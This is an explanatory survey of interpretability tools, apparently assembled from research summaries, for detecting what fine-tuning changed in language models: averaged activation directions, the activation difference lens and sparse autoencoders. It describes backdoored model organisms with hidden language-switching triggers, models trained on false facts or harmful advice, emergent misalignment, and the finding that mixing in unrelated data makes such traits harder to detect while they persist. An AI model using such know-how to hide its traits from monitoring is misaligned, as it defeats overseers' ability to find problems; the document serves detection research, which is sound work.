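# Sparse autoencoders and learned encoders after linear directions: finding features in fine-tuned language models

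## Activations, features and what fine-tuning changes

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text piece by piece. Developers first train it on a very large body of general text, then usually fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Fine-tuning can turn a text predictor into a chat assistant or a coding tool, but it can also give the model habits that nobody intended, such as flattering its users. Interpretability researchers, who study the numbers inside such networks, therefore want to know what a given round of fine-tuning changed. Their simplest tool is a single direction, found by averaging. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's internal numbers as a long list of mostly zero entries. It takes more computation than averaging but yields many candidate findings at once.

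Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, define model diffing as the study of the mechanistic changes that fine-tuning introduces. They expect it to be easier than reverse-engineering a whole model, because fine-tuning typically uses far less computation than the original training and makes more targeted changes. They also note that many worrying behaviours emerge during fine-tuning, although the base model (the model before the fine-tuning under study) probably shows some of them already, at different rates and on different occasions.

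### From text to activations

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google DeepMind, has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens (Gemma Team, *Gemma 2*, 2024). The model looks up a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token. In Gemma 2 2B, each vector has 2,304 entries.

The vector then passes through 26 layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward block, which processes each token's vector on its own. Both blocks add their output to the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the total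 into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model turns those scores into probabilities for the next token (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*).

An activation is the list of numbers a model holds at one layer for one token. In the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, a prompt of 100 tokens produces 2,600 activations, one per token after each layer, or about six million numbers. Researchers hope to find features in these unlabeled numbers. A feature is a property of the input that the model itself represents, whether or not any tool has found it, such as that the text is in French or that the user is asking for something dangerous.

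### Concepts as directions

Every activation in Gemma 2 2B is a point in a 2,304-dimensional space, and a vector in that space is a direction. According to the linear representation hypothesis, many features correspond to directions, so the more strongly the model represents a text as French, the further the activation lies along the French direction. Early support came from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen". Researchers have since reported directions for truthfulness, sentiment and refusal in full language models, as *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) recounts.

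Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation means that an activation x is a weighted sum,

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ,

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i in the text and aᵢ is the direction that represents it. Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a probe vector bᵢ whose dot product with x (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the results) gives back zᵢ to within a small error.

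A feature's direction and the probe that measures it can differ. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with the features "cat" and "happy". As an example with invented numbers, suppose that in two dimensions the cat direction is (1, 0) and the happy direction is (0.6, 0.8). Measuring "cat" with the cat direction itself then gives a reading of 0.6 on a happy text with no cat in it. This false reading is called interference. The probe (1, −0.75) avoids it because its dot product is 1 with the cat direction and 0 with the happy direction.

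The repair is exact with two features and two dimensions. But a model presumably has to keep track of many more properties of text than its 2,304 dimensions, and no exact repair exists for that many. The superposition hypothesis is that models store more features than they have dimensions, in directions that overlap slightly. This can work because features are sparse, meaning that most are absent from most texts. If the directions for French and for legal citations overlap a little, a French text gives a faint false reading for legal citations, and a non-linear step in the network can set such small values to zero. Many faint readings can add up to a harmful error, but this seldom happens if only a few features are active at a time.

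Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated the effect in networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three, but when they were rare, it stored others in overlapping directions, provided its output had a non-linear step. They said it was very unclear how much of this generalises to real networks.

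Garg and colleagues later worked out how many features superposition can represent in principle. If at most k of m features are active at once, a width of the order of k² log m is enough for linear probes to read every feature. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the width. Non-linear decoders need a width of only about k log(m/k). These are growth rates, so they can't be used to calculate how many features Gemma 2 2B holds.

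Researchers don't agree on a single form of the linear representation hypothesis. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) distinguishes those who mean only that each feature lies along a one-dimensional direction from those who also require that representations add and scale as vectors do. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats it as a family of hypotheses. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a direction computed from a finite set of contrasting examples may be contaminated by other properties that happen to occur alongside the target. Researchers also dispute whether all of a model's directions together form a feature basis, a set in which its activations are in some sense written.

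### Why single neurons are poor units

A neuron is a single value inside a feedforward block after its non-linear step. Some neurons match one feature, but this seems to be rare in large language models, which may limit the neuron's usefulness as a unit of study. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. We would expect such mixtures if features outnumber neurons.

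Bricken and colleagues also found that a neuron can respond to more than one feature even without superposition. They consider a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron responds to one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it responds to two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training reduces the loss, so it favours the neuron that responds to two features.

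There is even less reason to study single coordinates in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues (2021) pointed out that the model would behave exactly as before if one rotated the whole stream together with every matrix that acts on it, so entry 1,507 of the 2,304 has no special meaning. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues therefore trained SAEs to look for meaningful directions, whether or not they align with coordinates.

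### Four kinds of change

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the numbers in its matrices, and this shifts its activations. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank fine-tuning, best known in the form of LoRA, freezes the original matrices and adds the product of two thin matrices to selected ones. A rank-16 addition to a 2,304 by 2,304 matrix has 73,728 trainable numbers, compared with about 5.3 million entries in the matrix itself. The rank limits the number of independent directions in the change to that matrix, but not in the resulting changes to activations after several non-linear steps.

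How much fine-tuning appears to change a model's activations depends on the measure. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fully fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B on 2,000 examples of a logical inference task, then compared activations before and after on held-out examples. At layer 22, their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was 0.960. When Chopra passed the same activations through an SAE trained on the original model, the similarity of the resulting codes was 0.557. Neither figure reliably measures the size of the change, because raw similarity can stay high when both sets of activations share large components, and an SAE's code can change sharply when a small movement carries an entry across its threshold.

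Nor does an overall figure tell a researcher which features changed and in what way. Four cases are worth separating.

| Change | In the base model | In the fine-tuned model | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added | The feature is absent | The feature is present | The model registers that a question concerns its own experiences |
| Strengthened | The feature is present but faint | The same inputs produce larger values | The user's wish for praise |
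| Weakened | The feature is present | The same inputs produce smaller values | Vulgar language, after training for politeness |
| Attached to a new trigger | The feature responds to its usual inputs | It also responds to inputs that used to leave it inactive | French output after a code word in an English prompt |

These kinds of change are hard to tell apart in real comparisons. Dumas and colleagues trained a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary shared by two models, on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. At first it seemed to contain thousands of latents (single entries of the learned code) that belonged only to the chat model. Closer measurement showed that most of these were in both models and differed only in strength. An improved crosscoder left a smaller set of convincing chat-only latents, including one that responds to "The Eiffel tower is in Texas" but stays at zero for the true statement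 about Paris. Dumas and colleagues also warn that an SAE trained on the chat model will tend to miss an old latent that the chat model uses in a new context, whereas a crosscoder will learn a chat-specific latent for it, which makes the change look like an addition.

A behaviour can also fade while the feature behind it stays intact. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) analyses an idealised model in which the encoder, the part that turns a context into an internal vector, stays fixed and only the final linear map is trained. Fine-tuning then changes the model's predictions without changing its internal vectors, so a researcher who compared only the activations before the final map would miss the change.

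Nobody has a complete list of what fine-tuning did to an ordinary chat model, so it is hard to tell which tool has described it best. Researchers therefore also build model organisms, which are models deliberately fine-tuned to have a known trait, and check whether a tool finds that trait. Dumas and colleagues proposed this kind of test because their earlier comparison of Gemma models had no known right answer.

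### Detecting, controlling and discovering

Claims about interpretability tools often conflate three tasks: detection, control and discovery. Detection means testing whether the activations reveal the presence of a known concept. Control means testing whether an intervention changes what the model does. The intervention is usually steering, which means adding a vector to the activations, or fixing their value along a direction, while the model runs. Discovery means finding what fine-tuning changed without starting from a known concept.

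Being able to detect a feature is weak evidence that one can control it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models that continue an English prompt in French or German when it contains a hidden trigger. In the one-billion-parameter model, the trigger was decodable from early and middle layers. Yet adding an SAE direction to prompts without the trigger mostly produced the target language in 4% of cases or fewer. The best result for French was 26%, at layer 11, and German never passed 1%. Removing the selected latents worked much better, cutting the triggered French by at least 0.8 at layers 2 to 8 and the triggered German by up to 0.68. These figures concern single SAE directions in a small model, and another vector might have steered it better. But Garg and colleagues' distinction gives a general reason to expect gaps between detection and control, since the best vector for measuring a feature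 need not be the vector that represents it.

Discovering an unknown behavior is a different problem from detecting or controlling a known one. A researcher can subtract the average activation on non-refusals from the average on refusals, and the resulting direction may both detect refusal and control it. But the researcher can't use that direction to find out that the same fine-tuning also taught the model to recommend one company's products. Discovering that requires either a comparison that doesn't assume which behavior changed or a tool that generates candidate features.

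### One number, a sparse list or a sentence

The tools differ most plainly in what they produce from an activation. A direction gives one number per token, its dot product with the activation. This number is easy to plot and to set a threshold on, and the same direction can be used for steering. An SAE gives a long list of numbers, only a few of which are non-zero. In *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, the lists have from about 16,400 to about a million entries. *Gemma Scope* calls the learned directions latents, to distinguish them from the features the model is supposed to have, and each latent is only a candidate feature until someone has tested it. A verbaliser, which is a language model trained to take activations as input and describe them or answer questions about them, gives text. Anyone can read the text, but it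 may not be true of the activation.

The first of these codes, a direction, requires only two sets of activations and a subtraction. The others require far more computation. Lieberum and colleagues contrast SAEs with steering vectors and probes on this point, saying that SAEs can take a great deal of computation and be difficult to train. Their collection of more than 400 SAEs took over a fifth as much computation as training GPT-3, and about 20 pebibytes of stored activations. A single SAE needs much less. At the speed they report for one with 131,000 latents (45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 tokens on eight TPUv3 chips), training on eight billion tokens would take about a day, not counting the time to produce and store the activations. Teams can also download the SAEs for free, though Lieberum and colleagues trained most of them on models that had not been chat-tuned.

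The order in which a team tries these tools is therefore a research decision as well as a budgetary one. Starting with a direction gives an early answer to a narrow question. If steering along it reproduces the trait, an SAE is worth its cost only if it finds something more. But the team may stop too soon, because an average can merge several changes into one vector and still steer well. Starting with an SAE reduces that risk somewhat, but it leaves the team with thousands of latents to interpret and steering tests to run on the promising ones. It is also hard to know how much certainty the extra spending adds, since Lieberum and colleagues observe that there is no consensus on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality.

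## Finding a fine-tuned model's changes with a single direction

If a team suspects that fine-tuning has caused a chat model to flatter its users, they can test this with the difference in means, a direction computed by averaging. The test needs only a few dozen examples and no training.

### From two averages to a steered model

The team starts with two sets of cases that differ in the property of interest and in as little else as possible. Here, one set could contain flattering answers to 72 questions and the other plain answers to the same 72. The team runs the model on both and records the activations at one layer. If H⁺ is the collection of activations from the flattering set and H⁻ the collection from the plain set, the difference in means is

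v = (1/|H⁺|) Σ h⁺ − (1/|H⁻|) Σ h⁻,

where |H⁺| and |H⁻| are the numbers of activations in the two collections. Anything equally present in both sets, such as the topics of the questions, cancels in the subtraction.

In *AXBENCH*, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) computed each direction from only 144 examples, half with the concept and half without.

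*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied contrastive activation addition, a version of the method that pairs each positive example with a negative one, on 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Each pair gives its own difference vector. Steering was more reliable where these vectors pointed in similar directions, and where v separated the positive activations cleanly from the negative ones. A team can calculate both quantities before generating any steered text, so checking them first can save work.

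To steer, the team adds a multiple of v to the activation at the same layer for every token, while the model writes:

h′ = h + αv.

A positive α should produce more flattery and a negative α less. One can also set the activation's value along the direction to a constant c, using h′ = h + (c − h·v̂)v̂, where v̂ is v rescaled to length 1. Choosing c = 0 removes the activation's component along that direction.

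The right α depends on the length of v, the layer and the model, so researchers try many values. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on ten instructions per concept. They picked the best strength on five of the instructions and scored it on the other five, so that a lucky choice would not inflate the result. A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero, so a response that flatters the user but never answers the question scores zero.

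The whole sweep is more informative than its best point. If flattery rises steadily with α while the answers remain fluent, and falls when α is negative, the team has good reason to think that v controls the trait. The evidence is much weaker if flattery appears only at strengths where the text is incoherent, since a strong enough push along any of many directions will produce odd text. In *AXBENCH*, responses followed their instructions less well at larger strengths for every steering method.

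### How a linear probe's direction differs

A linear probe is another way to get a direction from two labelled sets. Training adjusts the probe's vector w until the sigmoid of h·w is as close as possible to 1 on the positive set and 0 on the negative set. Unlike the difference in means, which depends only on the two averages, the probe also depends on how widely the activations scatter around them.

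In an invented example, two sets of activations have averages that differ by 1 in each of two coordinates, so the difference in means is (1, 1). Within each set, the first coordinate has variance 1 and the second has variance 9. If the activations in each set are normally distributed with uncorrelated coordinates, the best linear probe divides each difference by the variance, which gives the direction (1, 1/9). The probe gives little weight to the second coordinate because it is noisier, even though the averages differ by the same amount in both. If the later layers respond mainly to the second coordinate, the probe's direction will classify well but steer badly.

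Garg and colleagues distinguish the vector that represents a feature from the vector that best measures it, and this distinction matters in practice. In *AXBENCH*, probes matched difference in means at detecting concepts but were worse at steering, so a team with a good probe should still compute the difference in means before concluding that a trait can't be steered.

### Contrasting prompts and contrasting models

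The flattery direction comes from a contrast between two sets of text within one model. A fine-tuned model also allows a contrast between two models on the same text:

δ = average over x of [h_ft(x) − h_base(x)],

where h_ft(x) and h_base(x) are the activations of the fine-tuned and base models for the same token in the same context. This subtraction makes sense because the fine-tuned model started from the base model's weights and usually stays close to them. Two models trained from scratch could represent the same features in unrelated coordinates, and the difference between their activations would mean little.

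To contrast prompts, a team must already have a concept in mind, such as flattery, and the contrast shows where the model represents it. Contrasting the two models shows what changed on average, so the team doesn't have to guess the change beforehand, but somebody then has to work out what δ represents. A direction found by contrasting prompts is labeled from the start, but fine-tuning may not have changed it. For example, the base model may well already have a flattery direction that works perfectly for steering.

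The dot product δ·v̂ measures how far fine-tuning has moved the model along the flattery direction on ordinary text. Suppose the average value along v̂ is 1.2 in the base model and 3.0 in the fine-tuned one, and the flattering and plain sets are 6 apart along the same direction. Fine-tuning has then moved the model's average toward flattery by 30% of the distance between the sets. Steering the fine-tuned model alone can't measure this change.

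### The activation difference lens

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested the contrast between models most thoroughly. They used 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had been trained on synthetic documents to believe a false fact, such as incorrect cake-baking tips or a report that Kansas voters had accepted an abortion ban. Six had been trained on harmful medical, financial or sporting advice, and six played a guessing game around a secret word. The last had developed a preference for cats after training on sequences of numbers.

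The researchers treated each organism's training as unknown. They ran the organism and its original model on 10,000 samples of ordinary pretraining text, unrelated to the fine-tuning, and kept the middle-layer activations for the first five tokens. At each position, they subtracted one model's activation from the other's and averaged the differences over the samples, which gave five vectors per organism. They call their method for interpreting these vectors the activation difference lens.

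One part of the lens uses Patchscope, an existing technique, to turn a vector into words. The researchers gave the fine-tuned model a prompt that repeats a few arbitrary tokens ("man → man", "hello → hello") and ends with a question mark. At the question mark, they replaced the middle-layer activation with a scaled copy of the difference vector. Because the prompt sets up a pattern of repetition, the model then gives higher next-token probability to words related to whatever the vector represents. They used three versions of the prompt with different filler tokens to help weed out words that came from the prompt itself, and a language model picked the scale that gave the most coherent list.

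For the Gemma 3 1B model with false baking tips, the top word was "Culinary", with a probability of 0.516. The list for the cat-loving model included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Across the organisms, another language model judged 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens relevant to the training topic. These percentages are somewhat high because they come from the best of the five positions for each organism.

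The other part of the lens is steering. Minder and colleagues added each vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered 20 everyday prompts, at the highest strength that still gave coherent text in at least eight of ten trial answers. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat-lover model offered a "cozy cat coffee", and the model trained on risky financial advice recommended tripling the risk. Steered answers were also much closer to the fine-tuning data than unsteered ones, as measured with a text-embedding model.

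To test whether these clues were enough to identify the training objective, the researchers gave them to an investigating agent built on GPT-5. The agent received the word lists and one steered and one unsteered answer to each of the 20 prompts. It could then question the fine-tuned and original models, and each interaction sent one prompt to both. A black-box agent could also ask questions but received only the unsteered answers. Another model graded each agent's final description from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the true training objective. For a false-fact organism, a grade of 2 required identifying the general topic, and higher grades required identifying particular facts.

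| Agent | Interactions allowed | Organisms with grade 2 or higher | Organisms with grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Black box | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The lens helped far more than extra questions, since the agent that had it did better with no questions than the black-box agent did with 50. Minder and colleagues found no credible difference between using GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. The black-box agent did well on the guessing-game models, which openly talk about their game. The 1% in the last column doesn't correspond to a whole number of the 33 organisms, so it is safest to read it as almost none.

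Averaged differences revealed the topic of the training in nearly every case, but seldom its details. For example, an investigator using this method could learn that a model had been trained on cake baking, but not which of its baking tips were false.

### Why narrow training is so easy to detect

A model trained on baking documents has traces of baking in its activations even on the first words of an unrelated web page. Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting causes this. All the training documents share a topic, so the model can lower its training loss by representing that topic regardless of the text.

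They tested this by undoing the shift along one difference vector δ and leaving the rest of the activation alone:

h̃ = P h_base + (I − P) h_ft, where P = δδᵀ/‖δ‖².

The matrix P picks out the part of an activation that lies along δ, and I is the identity matrix. The new activation therefore matches the base model along δ and the fine-tuned model in every other direction. In all three models tested, the swap worsened predictions on the fine-tuning documents. It improved the Qwen and Llama models' predictions on ordinary text, as one would expect if the shift were overfitting. Gemma 3 1B's predictions on ordinary text became slightly worse, but swapping along comparison vectors had a similar effect, so its result is hard to interpret.

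If the explanation is right, more varied training data should weaken the traces, and it did. The researchers mixed pretraining text into the 40,000 synthetic documents that taught each false fact. Adding one pretraining sample for every ten documents made the traces much fainter. With equal numbers of each, no agent's average grade rose above 2. Some of this reduction came with weaker learning of the false facts. That loss was largest in Llama 3.2 1B, where the traces fell to the baseline at the lowest mixing ratio, and considerably smaller in the other two models.

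Mixing chat data into the harmful-advice training had a milder effect. It weakened the traces, but the agent still got better grades than the best black-box agent. The models also remained misaligned, so changing the training mix can evidently make a trait harder to find without removing it.

Ordinary chat training may be even harder to detect. When Minder and colleagues compared three base models with their official chat versions, the lens showed no clear sign of chat training. The one apparent exception, in Qwen3 1.7B, came from seven Chinese phrases, such as "on the basis of", at a single position. Three image-and-text models adapted to biomedicine, food and satellite images also showed almost no traces, although the agent could still describe the training in some cases. In other experiments, steering worked best from the middle layer, while the word lists improved towards the last one.

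Narrow model organisms therefore make the method look better than it is. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible when building them, as long as the model keeps the intended trait. Difference in means will probably succeed on an organism trained without that data, but that is not a reason to expect the same from a commercial chat model with a broad training mix.

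### A shared direction for misalignment

Some of Minder and colleagues' model organisms exhibit emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples leads to bad behaviour on unrelated prompts. For instance, a model fine-tuned to give dangerous medical advice may also give harmful answers about other subjects. If several such models learned the same general tendency from different sets of examples, one direction might capture it in all of them.

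*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that researchers have found similar misalignment directions in independently fine-tuned models and have changed the models' behaviour by intervening along them. The most demanding version of this experiment removes one fine-tuned model's direction from another model's activations, using h′ = h − (h·v̂)v̂, where h is the second model's activation and v̂ is the first model's direction scaled to unit length. If the second model then behaves well and keeps its other abilities, its misalignment must depend on something that the first model's direction also picks out.

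Similarity between the directions alone would be weaker evidence. These directions usually come from contrasts between aligned and misaligned responses, which may produce similar differences in any model that processes them. A useful control would be to run the base model on the same responses and compute the same difference. If the resulting vector is nearly the same, the direction existed before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning at most strengthened it.

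A direction common to several models would not show that they produce it in the same way. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* examines this question in three low-rank fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. It estimates a misalignment direction in each model and traces it to individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. It tests separately whether the same heads recur across the models, whether those heads affect behaviour, and whether they do the same job in each model.

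A single direction may not explain everything that fine-tuning changes. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour across eight open models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could have very different mixes of these behaviours. A shared direction might account for what these models have in common, but a team that measured only movement along it could mistake two different problems for the same one.

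Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained models alternately on aligned and misaligned data and reproduced emergent misalignment. Good data seemed to reverse it quickly, but this effect largely disappeared once they controlled for response length. They also found that some internal signs of misalignment reported in earlier work, including abrupt changes in the low-rank weights, did not consistently track behaviour. These signs are not activation directions, so this finding doesn't refute the shared direction. The length effect is still a reason to check whether the responses used to compute that direction differ in length. If the misaligned responses are shorter than the aligned ones, the difference in means will contain a length component, which could look the same in every model.

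### Persona vectors

Researchers searched for one trait, emergent misalignment, after noticing it. Persona vectors make the search more systematic by giving each of many character traits its own direction. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applies this idea to 53 traits in four behavioural domains. It credits the idea to Chen and colleagues (2025), who extended contrastive activation addition.

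According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the procedure needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. An automatic pipeline turns the description into a direction at each layer, and the researcher keeps the direction from the layer where steering has the strongest effect. Adding a negative multiple of that direction can then suppress a trait that fine-tuning introduced.

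The vectors are also useful before and during training. *VSPO* (2026) notes that researchers have used them to monitor shifts in personality. The simplest method is to compute the dot product δ·v̂ from above for every trait on the list at regular intervals. A rise along the flattery direction would warn the team early, possibly before anyone had noticed a difference in the model's answers. The warning would still be a prediction about behaviour, so the team would have to check it against what the model writes.

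Researchers can also use the flattery vector to prevent a model from learning to flatter, by adding it to the model's activations during fine-tuning. As an idealised example with invented numbers, suppose the training data reward answers that require a value of 3 along the flattery direction, and the model currently has 0. Ordinary training would adjust the weights until they produce the 3. If the added vector supplies it instead, training no longer pushes the weights in that direction. When the researchers stop adding the vector after training, the value returns to 0. A real model can learn to flatter through several directions and layers, and a vector that covers only one of them doesn't prevent changes in the others.

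A list of 53 traits covers far more possible changes than a single suspected trait, but it can still miss a new behavior that nobody thought to describe.

### What a single vector can miss or mix up

The contrast between models avoids the need for a list, but its average has a price. Suppose that fine-tuning made several changes, and that change i occurs on a fraction pᵢ of tokens, where it shifts the activation by an average amount sᵢ along the direction aᵢ. The difference in means is then

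δ = p₁s₁a₁ + p₂s₂a₂ + … + pₙsₙaₙ.

A shift of size 1 on every token adds 1 to the average, while a shift of size 40 on one token in 10,000 adds only 0.004, which is too little to find. A hidden response to a code word is this kind of rare, large change, and random web text may never contain the code word. Changes can also cancel in the average, as when fine-tuning strengthens a feature in some contexts and weakens it equally in others.

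δ still combines the changes that don't average out into a single vector. If a model has become both more flattering and more long-winded, δ points somewhere between the directions for those two changes, and steering with it may reproduce both.

Contrasts between prompts can also pick up properties that happen to accompany the target. In the *AXBENCH* training examples, for instance, GPT-4o mini wrote the positive responses, while the Gemma model to be steered wrote the negative ones. For a programming concept, all the positive examples also started from coding instructions, compared with about 15% of the negative examples. A difference in means computed from these sets could therefore include the style of GPT-4o mini and a general direction for code. Pairing examples on the same question removes much of this, but only for the properties that somebody thought to match. *VSPO* lists entanglement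 between attributes as a known weakness of steering, along with sensitivity to the choice of layer, the strength and how the vector is constructed.

Steering that works on average for a behaviour may do nothing for some prompts and have the opposite effect on others, according to research that Braun reviews. His own explanation is that a straight line sometimes poorly approximates how a model represents a behaviour. A pilot study should therefore report how many prompts showed a shift in the intended direction, as well as the mean effect.

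Even when steering with v succeeds, it doesn't show that the model itself uses v to produce the trait. Braun built vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt, and they steered about equally well despite pointing in clearly different directions. They can't all be the one direction that the model uses. Different vectors can steer equally well if, for example, some directions don't affect the later layers. If n is such a direction, v and v + n have exactly the same effect on the output. As *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* notes, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) proved more generally that steering vectors are not identifiable, meaning that their effects don't determine a unique vector.

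Removing or replacing a direction on the model's normal inputs is a better test of whether the model relies on it. In Minder and colleagues' swap, restoring the base model's value along δ made the fine-tuned model worse at predicting its training documents. A random vector is a weak baseline for this test because it may lie almost entirely in directions that don't affect later layers. Minder and colleagues instead used differences between random pairs of the base model's activations on chat text, and these had effects close to zero in most cases.

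But a direction that the model relies on may not be the only one that can serve the same function. Minder and colleagues also retrained three models on false facts while removing the five difference vectors from the activations throughout training. The traces weakened only modestly, and the agent's grades fell in only one of the three models.

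## How a sparse autoencoder works and what it adds

The difference in means is one vector, however many changes fine-tuning made. An SAE instead represents each activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from thousands, so separate changes can appear as separate directions.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a code z, and the decoder turns the code into an approximation of the activation, x̂:

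z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

In the smallest SAEs that Lieberum and colleagues trained on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, x has 2,304 entries and z has 16,384. Each latent has its own row of W_enc, the encoder vector wᵢ, and its own column of W_dec, the decoder vector dᵢ. Together, the two matrices contain about 75 million numbers. The vectors b_enc and b_dec are constant offsets, and the function σ sets most entries of z to zero.

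Written out, the decoder computes x̂ = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, which has the same form as the weighted sum in the linear representation hypothesis. Nobody knows the model's true directions or strengths, so the SAE has to learn both from examples. Training runs the language model over a large body of text, collects its activations and adjusts the SAE to reduce the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z).

The first term is the reconstruction error. S(z) is a penalty that grows as the code becomes less sparse, and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, a code with 16,384 entries could reproduce 2,304 numbers in infinitely many ways, most of which would mean nothing to a reader. Training does not require anyone to name a concept or label an example.

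### ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU

SAE variants differ mainly in σ and S. Bricken and colleagues used the ReLU function, σ(a) = max(a, 0), and an L1 penalty, which penalises the sum of the entries. The sum stands in for the number of non-zero entries, which researchers want to limit. Ordinary gradient-based training can't reduce that number directly because it changes in jumps.

The sum is an imperfect measure of sparsity. An SAE could halve it by halving every entry and doubling every decoder vector, which wouldn't make the code any sparser. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length of each decoder vector at 1. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They instead multiplied each entry in the penalty by the length of its decoder vector.

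The L1 penalty also makes the active entries too small, which researchers call shrinkage. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, illustrate this with a single latent. If the true strength is 1 and λ is 1, training chooses the latent's value z to minimise (1 − z)² + z, which is lowest at z = ½. This is half the true strength, even though z = 1 would reconstruct the activation perfectly. Their Gated SAE avoids this by calculating separately whether a latent is active and how large its value is, and applying the penalty only to the first calculation.

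A TopK SAE keeps the k largest entries for each token and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses the number of active latents directly, without a sparsity penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, tested whether TopK removes shrinkage. They kept the same latents active in each trained SAE and recalculated their values to best reconstruct the activation. The values tended to rise in ReLU SAEs, as expected if the penalty had shrunk them, but not in TopK SAEs.

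TopK uses the same number of latents for every token, however much the activation contains. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) instead pool the latent values for a batch of n tokens and keep the nk largest. Tokens still use k latents on average, but in one of their SAEs some used only one and others more than 80. After training, they replace the batch rule with a fixed threshold, estimated by averaging the smallest value kept in each of many batches. A token's code then no longer depends on the other tokens in the batch (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

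JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold θᵢ. Values below the threshold become zero, and values above it stay unchanged. For example, with the cat direction (1, 0) and the happy direction (0.6, 0.8), a happy text with no cat in it gives a false reading of 0.6 along the cat direction, which ReLU keeps because it is positive. Lowering the offset by 0.7 would remove the false reading, but it would also reduce the reading for a text with "cat" at strength 2 to 1.3. A threshold of 0.7 removes the false reading and leaves the 2 unchanged. However, it would also remove a faint cat reading of 0.5, and a very happy text could still pass the threshold.

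In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) train these thresholds with a penalty directly on the number of active latents. A tiny change in θᵢ usually leaves the loss for a given token unchanged, so the ordinary gradient is zero. Over many tokens, however, moving the threshold pushes a few values across it. They estimate the effect on the loss from tokens whose values lie close to the threshold. Training then raises θᵢ if dropping the latent on those tokens would add less than λ to the reconstruction error, and lowers it if dropping the latent would add more.

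None of the newer variants is clearly best. *Jumping Ahead* reports that JumpReLU reconstructed Gemma 2 9B's activations at least as well as TopK. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. But when they replaced Gemma's activations with the reconstructions, BatchTopK harmed the model's predictions less than JumpReLU did only at k = 16, the sparsest setting they tried. BatchTopK is more convenient, because reaching a chosen sparsity with JumpReLU means training with several values of λ. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK throughout.

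An SAE can reconstruct activations well from a sparse code without learning meaningful latents. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large SAE could give every possible activation its own latent. It would then reconstruct perfectly with one active latent per token but reveal no structure.

### Detecting with the encoder and steering with the decoder

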